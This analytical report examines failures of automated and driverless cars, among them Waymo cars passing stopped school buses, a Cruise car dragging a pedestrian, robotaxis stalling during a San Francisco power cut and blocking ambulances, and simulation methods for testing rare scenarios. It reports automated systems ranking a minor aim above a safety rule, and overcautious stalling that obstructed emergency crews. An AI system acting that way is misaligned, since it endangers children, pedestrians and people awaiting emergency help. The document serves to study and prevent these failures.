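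These systems have trouble with parked vehicles partly because of the same trade-off that led Uber to delay braking. Radar detects many stationary objects, such as signs, bridges and parked cars beside the lane. A system that braked for all of them would be dangerous on a motorway, so designers of older systems often made the software ignore stationary radar returns unless something else confirmed a hazard. This works well when the object is outside the lane, but the software can also ignore one that is in the lane.

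Flashing emergency lights may also make a vehicle harder for automated cars to detect. In their 2025 study *PaniCar*, Elad Feldman and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu filmed a vehicle with emergency lights in the dark and ran the footage through software that detects objects in camera images. The software's confidence that the object was a vehicle rose and fell with the flashes, at times dropping so low that the vehicle would no longer count as detected. The researchers called this perception failure a "digital epileptic seizure." They assessed seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, but their findings don't establish that flashing lights caused any particular crash.

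These crashes are weaker evidence about driverless cars for two reasons. First, each crash required the system to miss the vehicle and the driver to fail to react. If the system misses a parked fire engine with probability $m$, and the driver fails to react to such a miss with probability $d$, the chance of a crash is $m \times d$. A hundred crashes could come from a poor detector with fairly careful drivers or from a good detector with careless ones. Second, a Waymo car has laser sensors as well as cameras and radar. A laser sensor supplies its own light, so flashing lamps shouldn't disturb it in the same way, although it could have other weaknesses.

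### Where each failure occurred

None of the reports on the driverless cases shows a car correctly assessing a danger and then accepting it to save time. The flooded road comes closest, because the car detected the water and carried on, but it may have done so because it misjudged the depth. Competence also failed in different ways, through bad prediction in the case of the towed pickup and poor memory in the case of the officer's signal. In the table, "detected" means that the car registered the object or signal, even with the wrong label.

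| Case | Detected? | Correctly predicted? | What decided the outcome | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes, but never as a pedestrian | No, until 1.2 seconds before impact | Wrong path, then a rule against sudden braking | Competence gap, then priority error |
| Towed pickup | Probably | No | Wrong path | Competence gap |
| Telephone pole | Yes | Didn't move | Damage score too low | Wrong cost or wrong identification |
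| Gates and chains | Unclear | Not reported | Detection or response | Undecided |
| Flooded road | Yes | Depth perhaps misjudged | Slowing preferred to stopping | Priority error or misjudged risk |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | Signs not recognised | Not applicable | No closure registered | Safety-specific fragility |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | Unclear | Not reported | Perhaps the avoidance of another hazard | Priority error, missed closure or both |
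| Police officer's signal | Yes, then hidden | Missed the vehicle behind the traffic | Instruction not kept in force | Competence gap (memory) |
| Autopilot and emergency vehicles | Often only at the last moment | Varies | Late response and an inattentive driver | Weak evidence about driverless cars |

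## Why did robotaxis that had stopped for school buses drive on?

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign called the stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a bus that was letting students off. It then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left in front of it, near the students, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. The case led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency cited only this incident but thought there had probably been others, since the fleet was driving about two million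 miles a week.

The car stopped and then got around a bus in a tight space, so it could clearly brake and steer well enough. Waymo's later explanation for such passings describes a priority error more plainly than any of the company's other recall reports do.

### A feature for getting out of the way

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove the car on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

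The feature already existed and had not caused this behaviour before. The fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
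| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then goes on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers find the fault while studying a rise in school-bus passings |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's own safety board decides on a recall |

Waymo doesn't say whether the first known case is the one in Atlanta. It knew of no collisions related to the fault, but of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. By the time it decided on a recall, the fix had been in every car for two weeks. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, had already written to Waymo on 24 November for NHTSA's defects office to ask whether the company had a fix and planned to file a recall.

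### Why this counts as a priority error

Waymo's reports on the flooded road and the closed freeway lanes don't show whether the cars had understood the danger. In the school bus cases, the cars had already responded to the bus by slowing or stopping, and the safe action was to stay where they were. They moved because the software put a less important aim, staying out of other vehicles' way, first. Waymo changed that ranking in an update, and the software now "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary."

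Waymo had added the feature as a courtesy to other vehicles, not to help the car's own progress, and it still led cars to drive past children. A priority error can therefore involve any aim, even a considerate one, that the car puts above a more important one.

A simple version of a planner's cost calculation shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Let $q$ be the software's estimate of the probability that the waiting car is blocking a priority vehicle. Let $w_i$ be the weight on blocking such a vehicle and $w_b$ the weight on passing a school bus with its signals on. The car drives on when

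$$q\,w_i > w_b.$$

Waymo hasn't published its method, so these numbers are invented. If $w_i$ is 10 and $w_b$ is 4, the car moves off whenever $q$ is above 0.4. As long as the prediction software puts $q$ at about 0.1 beside a stopped school bus, the car stays stopped and nobody notices that the weights are wrong. If a new release puts $q$ at 0.6 in the same scene, the car drives on, even though no engineer has changed the weights. Raising $w_b$ above $w_i$ keeps the car stopped for every value of $q$, because a probability can't exceed 1.

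In CoinRun the surroundings changed, but here the car's own software changed while the streets and buses stayed the same. School buses aren't rare for the fleet either. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, quoted by Blad, said its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The recall is therefore strong evidence that driverless cars can make priority errors, but weak evidence that safety breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

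### Was it really a bad prediction?

Another possible explanation is that the software wrongly predicted what the bus would do, much as it did with the towed pickup in Phoenix, and then acted sensibly on that prediction. A school bus that is loading children isn't about to move, so a car stopped in front of it isn't holding it up. The timing supports this explanation, since the trouble began when Waymo changed the prediction method.

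Either a correct prediction about who was blocking whom or a correct ranking of priorities would have kept the cars still. The ranking fault was more serious because the old ranking could give the wrong answer even with perfect predictions. If a city bus really had been stuck behind a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus, driving on would have freed the city bus, but it would still have been illegal and dangerous. "Priority error" is therefore the better description, although a lapse in competence triggered it.

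A stronger reason for caution is that the account comes from Waymo, which benefits from an explanation in which its sensors worked and a single update was enough. The form's field for the cause is blank, so the explanation appears only in the description of the defect. NHTSA has requested the evidence needed to check it. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, covers video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with an explanation of each decision. If a car made the error Waymo describes, its log should show that the bus's signals were active and that the software still concluded the car was in the way.

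### Passings that the explanation doesn't cover

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. When a camera records a possible violation, a contractor's staff review the video, and school police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation.

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports 19 passings by the company's cars from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations, from all cities, to the fault, so some of the passings may have had a different cause. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying that some cars did not stop at all. A car that never stopped or slowed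 can't have started to wait and then driven on, so it may have missed the bus's signals. Atlanta's schools count nine passings since May 2025, and any before the August release must also have had another cause.

Five of Austin's 19 passings came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when it drove on. Waymo didn't finish updating the fleet until 17 November, so some of these five cars may have had the old software.

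That can't explain why Waymos passed stopped school buses in December and January. On 1 December, a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo passed it, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. In the 19 December case, a Waymo seemed to slow but not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

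In early December, Waymo spent four hours in a district parking lot testing two cars around seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests it was working on how well its cars recognise a bus's signals, a perception problem that a change in priorities wouldn't solve. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the session.

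Waymo also reported a "material improvement" since its update. Austin's figures are consistent with an improvement but don't establish one. The district's average had been 1.5 passings a week. Between 20 November and mid-January there were five more in about five school weeks, or one a week. At the earlier rate, we would expect seven or eight in that time, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 24% of the time.

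### The remote assistant's answer

The passing on 12 January had a different cause, which federal investigators describe in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). At 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

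The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another driver passed in the lane to its right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed.

This error differs from the one in the recall report. The car stopped correctly, then moved after a human gave it false information, not because of a rule about priority vehicles. The car and its assistant together failed to recognise a bus that was loading children, which makes this a failure of competence. The four drivers who had already gone past may have misled the assistant, but the NTSB hasn't given a reason for the mistake.

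A single wrong answer was enough to move the car, which also raises a question about the design. Waymo could require its cars to wait until their own cameras show that the lights are off and the stop arm is in. If the cameras did not show this clearly, the car would wait longer, sometimes behind a bus that was merely parked. Nearly six weeks before the car passed the bus, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote assistants use to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

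The NTSB is investigating this case together with similar ones in Austin, including one from two days later, when a robotaxi passed a bus on a special-needs route. It hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and it intends to issue safety recommendations.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the company's fix had worked. The agency can open a query without having found that a fix failed. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

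That statement can't rest on Austin's published count alone, since 19 of the 24 passings in it had happened by 20 November 2025. NHTSA must also have counted incidents in other cities, later ones in Austin, or cases from Waymo's own records. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from the AI-incident blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the query document, RQ26006, lists eight citations from Austin and withholds both Waymo's count and the total as confidential.

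Without those numbers, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even if the fix worked well, more incidents could have happened after it than before.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If the passings also stopped around then, the later incidents all fell within about 14 school weeks. For those to outnumber the incidents in the nine weeks before the fix, the weekly number can't have dropped by much more than a third. That would be disappointing, though if the fleet was growing, incidents per car could have fallen further.

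Waymo's claim about citations, if correct, would be good evidence of a later improvement. At Austin's winter rate of one passing a week, Waymo would have received about 20 citations over the roughly 20 school weeks from April to May and from August to early November. The November 2025 fix can't explain all of the improvement, because passings continued for months after it. The claim is weaker evidence for cities without cameras on every bus, where a car can pass a bus without being cited. The first known case, which Waymo found itself, led to no citation.

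*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, an article on the French-language car site EcoloAuto, reports that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to keep discussing how recalls should work for driving software that developers can update over time.

### Do Waymo's cars do better than human drivers?

Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It declined to suspend service near Austin's schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In January, Peña called the cars' performance around school buses "superior to human drivers". Neither statement came with figures for how often Waymo's cars or human drivers illegally pass a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers before it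 decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them. Publicly, the company pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, which excludes illegal passings that injure nobody.

The claim that robotaxis do better than human drivers around school buses isn't implausible, since human drivers do badly. State school-transport directors estimate from surveys that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them while the Waymo was stopped.

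Austin's school district now records a little over 7,000 passings of stopped school buses a year by all vehicles. Waymo's cars accounted for 24 in roughly half a school year, which would be about 48 in a full one, or 0.7% of the total. They did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that encountered a stopped school bus. Calculating that share requires knowing how often Waymo's cars encountered one, which NHTSA asked for in its letter of 3 December.

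Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, pointed out that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, while Waymo got 24. This is an unfair measure of how well the cars drive, because a whole fleet meets far more stopped buses in a semester than one person does. But it does reflect a difference in how mistakes get corrected. A citation may persuade one driver to be more careful, but a software fault will lead cars across Waymo's fleet to repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software.

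## What goes wrong when the car stops or pulls over for safety?

The Waymo cars that passed school buses drove on when they should have stayed still. In other incidents, a car did harm by stopping or by what it did just afterward.

An ADS needs a fallback routine for when it can't carry on normally. A broken sensor, a collision or a scene that the software can't resolve can trigger it. Regulators call the end state a minimal risk condition. With nobody in the car to take over, that condition is nearly always a stopped car.

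The car can stop where it is or pull over first. Stopping in the lane takes little skill, but it blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Pulling over avoids both problems, but the car has to drive to the roadside with whatever is wrong with it. Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, ranked faults on a five-level scale, which it included in investigation reports filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The car made simpler manoeuvres when it could do less. With a minor fault, it kept driving. At the third level it pulled over to a safe place, and at the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. At the fifth, it had lost its main driving functions and stopped quickly in its lane.

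Cruise's cars followed a separate procedure after a collision. According to the company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car's response depended on what it had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was.

Both procedures treat a stationary car as safe. This is usually reasonable, because a stationary car can't run anybody over. But the assumption fails when somebody urgently needs to get past, and it doesn't help determine whether the car can safely move to a better spot.

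### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman had walked into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

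Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what followed from the car's data and video:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, to pull over |
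| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a second fallback |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calls its analysis independent, but Cruise hired the firm and supplied the data. The analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's account of the companies' conduct. It matters less for the sequence of events, which is based on recordings and is unfavourable to Cruise's software.

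The car could hardly have avoided the first contact, because to miss the woman completely it would have had to start braking the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

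The software then stopped tracking the woman consistently as she tumbled. The car sped up from 18.4 to 19.1 mph while she lay in front of it. Earlier braking might have made the impact milder, though Exponent didn't estimate by how much.

The software made a worse mistake after the impact, when it placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it. To work out which part of the car had made contact, it used the latest tracking data for the object it had hit. The laser sensors that supplied those data detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. Cruise's procedure treated a side collision as less serious than a frontal one, so the response was an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

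The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position. The car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

A different safety check ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the car's left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car immediately. It still had not identified a person under the car, although a side camera had her lower legs in view throughout.

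Each routine did what Cruise had designed it to do with the information it received, but the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. The main failure was therefore a narrow failure of competence. Recognising her as a person wouldn't have changed the response, because after a collision the software already treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

Cruise's procedure also made the questionable choice to put clearing the lane ahead of checking what the car had hit, so the car was allowed to drive on after a side collision with something that might be a person. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have continued without investigating. The Cruise car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too little time for a remote assistant to look at the cameras. According to Cruise's notes from later interviews, one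 assistant saw and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either assistant to confirm this.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur through the same fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in all. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such event over five million miles was

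$$1 - e^{-5/100} \approx 5\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 39\%.$$

Cruise was therefore somewhat unlucky to run into the fault so early. If a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's has, had the same fault, it could expect such a collision every two and a half to 25 weeks. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless systems and said that the car would have stayed still with the updated version.

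### Cars in the way of emergency crews

In its July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

These complaints involve different mistakes. A car that drives past flares isn't cautious enough, while a car that stops in front of an ambulance may be following a cautious rule. If a developer made its cars stop more readily when a scene looked unusual, fewer would drive into fires, but more might block nearby streets.

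Both problems had appeared in San Francisco by 2023. In January of that year, a firefighter reported that a driverless car kept rolling towards the hoses at a fire on Hayes Street, even after he shouted at it and banged on its hood, according to Mission Local. By August, the fire department had recorded 55 cases of interference by driverless cars in six months. Some cars ran through emergency tape, while others blocked firehouse driveways or didn't move, forcing fire engines to back up and take another street, according to KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023).

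Fifty-five episodes in six months is about two a week in one city, at a time when the fleets were much smaller than they are now. This supports NHTSA's refusal to treat emergency scenes as "edge cases". The letter includes no count or company names, so we can't tell from it whether interference per mile has risen or fallen since.

A stopped car can block emergency vehicles, as happened in Austin on 1 March 2026. A gunman opened fire outside a bar on West Sixth Street, and the first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that the car was going to pick up a rider nearby.

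According to Particle.news' *Waymo Robotaxi Briefly Blocks Austin Ambulance During Mass Shooting Response*, Waymo said the car had identified a blocked road, started a U-turn and then briefly yielded. If this second-hand account is accurate, it was sensible to turn round and to give way to an ambulance. But stopping lets an ambulance through only if the car leaves room to pass, and this one had stopped sideways across the street.

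A remote assistant didn't get the car out of the way. A police officer got in and drove it off, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). City officials later said up to five Waymos had blocked first responders that night, according to a headline collected by the AI Incident Database.

The head of the ambulance service said crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. But the service had sent more than 20 units, and the ambulance the Waymo blocked wasn't the first to arrive. The same delay could matter much more when only one ambulance is on its way to a cardiac arrest.

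NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions and would continue to use its enforcement powers. It noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that it is unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same offence.

California has more specific rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, and no others may enter while the emergency lasts. These emergency provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, according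 to Digital Policy Alert.

An exclusion zone is useful because a car no longer has to recognise a fire scene by its flares. If Texas had had the same rule, and Austin officials had declared a zone in the first few minutes after the shooting, the car on Nueces Street might never have got there. The rule works less well at the start of an emergency, before anybody has had time to declare a zone. It also requires cars already inside the zone to leave, but a car stopped beside a fire hose may do less harm by staying put until a firefighter can guide it out, and a car with a fault may be unable to move.

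### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

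Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software already treated a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but cars sometimes asked a human for confirmation first, a precaution Waymo had introduced early in its service. With so many signals out, the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

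Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, but a small increase in demand can cause a long queue. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the staff can answer them at a lower rate $\mu$, the backlog after a time $t$ is

$$(\lambda - \mu)\,t.$$

In an invented example, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. When 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If that doubles to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits ten minutes for an answer. In practice the backlog would grow more slowly after a while, because a stuck car doesn't reach the next dark signal.

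Waymo says the precaution had worked during smaller outages. It works when only a few cars need help at once, which is true of most problems on the road but not of a large power cut. Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could easily be worse, because it might also damage the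 phone networks that connect cars to their remote assistants.

### When caution does the harm

A general competence gap doesn't explain the cars' trouble during the power cut well, because they crossed dark intersections thousands of times. Their caution carried over from small outages to a large one and caused trouble there, much as the game agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. For the cars that could have crossed safely without help, a rule about asking first overrode a correct decision to go, which was a priority error on the side of caution.

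"Safety" in driving is therefore a collection of behaviours, including stopping, giving way, pulling over and asking for help. One can carry over to a new situation while another fails. A behaviour can also carry over perfectly and still do harm, because its effect depends on the surroundings. A test that counts only collisions and broken traffic rules might miss this harm and give a nearly perfect safety score to a stalled fleet that is blocking an ambulance.

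Defenders of the cautious approach can reply that stopping is still better than guessing. A car that wrongly enters a dark intersection can kill someone within a second or two, but waiting unnecessarily usually delays other people by only a few minutes and can be corrected. The Cruise case supports this argument, because the car had stopped and dragged the woman only when its fallback moved it again. Cruise's remedy was to make the car stay still.

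The reply is convincing when one car is unsure for a short time. Let $p$ be the probability that asking a human prevents a crash, $H$ the harm of that crash, $w$ the wait for an answer and $c$ the harm done by each minute of waiting. Asking is worthwhile when

$$pH > cw.$$

Suppose a check prevents one crash in every 10,000 crossings, and a crash is as bad as blocking a lane for 20,000 minutes. The check is then worth a wait of up to two minutes. It is clearly worthwhile if the reply comes within 30 seconds, but not if the request is queued for ten minutes, even though the intersection is equally dangerous in both cases. If an ambulance is behind the car, $c$ rises sharply and even two minutes may be too long.

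A sensible fallback would therefore depend on how long the car has been standing and what it is blocking. It would also need a safeguard against the Cruise error, such as a rule that a car never moves after a collision until a human has looked at its cameras. Under that rule, cars would have to wait their turn for review after an earthquake, when many might register impacts at once.

Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks. Whether the change makes the cars safer overall depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

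## How are rare scenarios found and tested?

Waymo's rule of asking a human before crossing a dark intersection had worked in small power cuts, so only a test with a very large power cut would have exposed the problem. Developers can't wait for every such event to happen on the road. They have five main ways to find or create rare scenes earlier, and each can provide different evidence.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
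|---|---|---|
| Mining fleet logs | That a scene really occurs, and roughly how often | Misses scenes that the selection rules don't cover |
| Staged tests on a closed course | How the real car handles a scene with its own sensors and brakes | Covers few scenes, all of them planned |
| Replaying recorded scenes with changes | Whether one change in the software or the scene alters the outcome | Recorded road users don't react to the car |
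| Searching a simulator for failures | That a failure is possible, and sometimes how likely it is | Depends on how realistic the simulated world is |
| Generating scenes with learned models | How the software responds to scenes nobody has recorded | A flaw in the scene can look like a flaw in the car |

### Recorded, staged and generated scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo mined its driving logs for a public dataset of rare scenes. Waymo first used written rules to find candidates, such as debris in the car's path, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the road. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or about one in every 3,000 miles driven.

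This share depends heavily on what counts as rare, since Motional kept about 1% of its driving. Waymo's rules rely on labels that its software has already given objects and their movements, so they may miss hazards that the software never detected. The reviewers could only discard false finds, not add missed scenes. Waymo also used an AI model, Gemini, to search its logs for specific unusual objects, but someone has to think of each object first.

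A developer can replay a recorded scene with new software, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. Replay is good evidence about a single change because everything else stays the same. It becomes less reliable once the car behaves differently than it did in the recording. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind doesn't react and may drive straight through the car. Simulated drivers can react, but then the result depends on how well they imitate people.

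Researchers can also edit hazards into camera images, as Luo and colleagues did for ExceptionDrive. Generative models can create whole scenes, or fill in the side and rear views that a dash-cam clip lacks. Wagner and colleagues warn that realistic rendering of this kind takes a lot of computation and tends to produce visual artefacts. A car that brakes in a generated scene may be reacting to an artefact instead of the hazard.

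Closed courses avoid this problem. Waymo's school-bus tests in an Austin parking lot used real lights and stop arms. But staging a scene takes time, and nobody can set up thousands of variations this way.

### Searching for failures

Simulators make thousands of variations cheap. Most automatic searches for failures repeat the same loop:

1. Choose the parameters of a scene, such as how fast another car is going and how small a gap it leaves when it cuts in.
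2. Simulate the scene with the driving software in control.
3. Score how close the run came to a crash.
4. Shift the choice of parameters towards the most dangerous runs, and start again.

The score has to be graded, because if it recorded only "crash" or "no crash", nearly every early run would get the same mark and the search would have nothing to guide it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the minimum time to collision. The time to collision is roughly how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed, and the score is its lowest value during the run. The paper scores danger rather than whether the car behaved correctly, because correct behaviour is hard to define. For example, a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck breaks a rule, but few people would say it behaved wrongly.

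A successful search proves that a failure is possible in the simulator. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen on the road, because the search is designed to pick dangerous parameters.

### Estimating how often a failure would happen

Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a scene $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ the probability with which the search samples it. After $n$ runs, the estimated failure rate is

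$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the run's weight. If the search samples a scene 1,000 times as often as it occurs in real traffic, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate equals the true rate on average, as long as the search has some chance of sampling every scene in which the car could fail.

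Suppose the true rate is one failure in a million runs. In plain simulation, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ as a fraction of the true rate $p$. Getting it down to 10% takes 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs. Now suppose a search produces failures in 10% of its runs, each with a weight of 0.00001. The average is still one in a million, but the relative standard error is

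$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,n}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which reaches 10% after only 900 runs.

Real searches are harder because the weights vary. The weight of a run is the product of one factor for each time step, so small differences compound. If each of 100 factors is 10% larger for one crash than for another, the first crash's weight is about 14,000 times the second's.

Uneven weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose two kinds of failure each account for half of the one-in-a-million rate, and the search produces the first kind in 10% of its runs but the second in only one run in 10,000. A search of 900 runs has a 91% chance of missing the second kind, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 9% of cases, the second kind appears at least once, each time with a weight of 0.005, and the estimate jumps to six times the true rate or more. If the search can never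 produce the second kind, the estimate stays at half the true rate however long the search runs, and the error can't be detected from the results.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold with a limited number of runs. Such guarantees still require correct real-world probabilities as inputs.

### The curse of rarity

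Much of current practice goes back to the 2023 paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars in a simulator to create danger. These cars mostly drove as real ones do, but at selected moments one of them made a hazardous move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. The researchers trained the network only on moments with a meaningful risk of a crash, which on a short highway meant discarding 99.8% of the time steps.

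On 400 metres of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about three of every 1,000 runs in hostile traffic, compared with 1.6 of every ten million in ordinary simulated traffic. When the hostile-traffic results were weighted to reflect ordinary traffic, the crash rate matched the one from ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to reach the chosen precision, while the hostile-traffic method needed 91,000 on average.

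Uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long. If every crash had the same weight, that precision, a 90% interval of plus or minus 30%, would take about 30 crashes, which the hostile traffic would have produced in about 9,300 runs. The match between the two methods is only as exact as the ordinary simulation, which produced about 37 crashes in 234 million runs.

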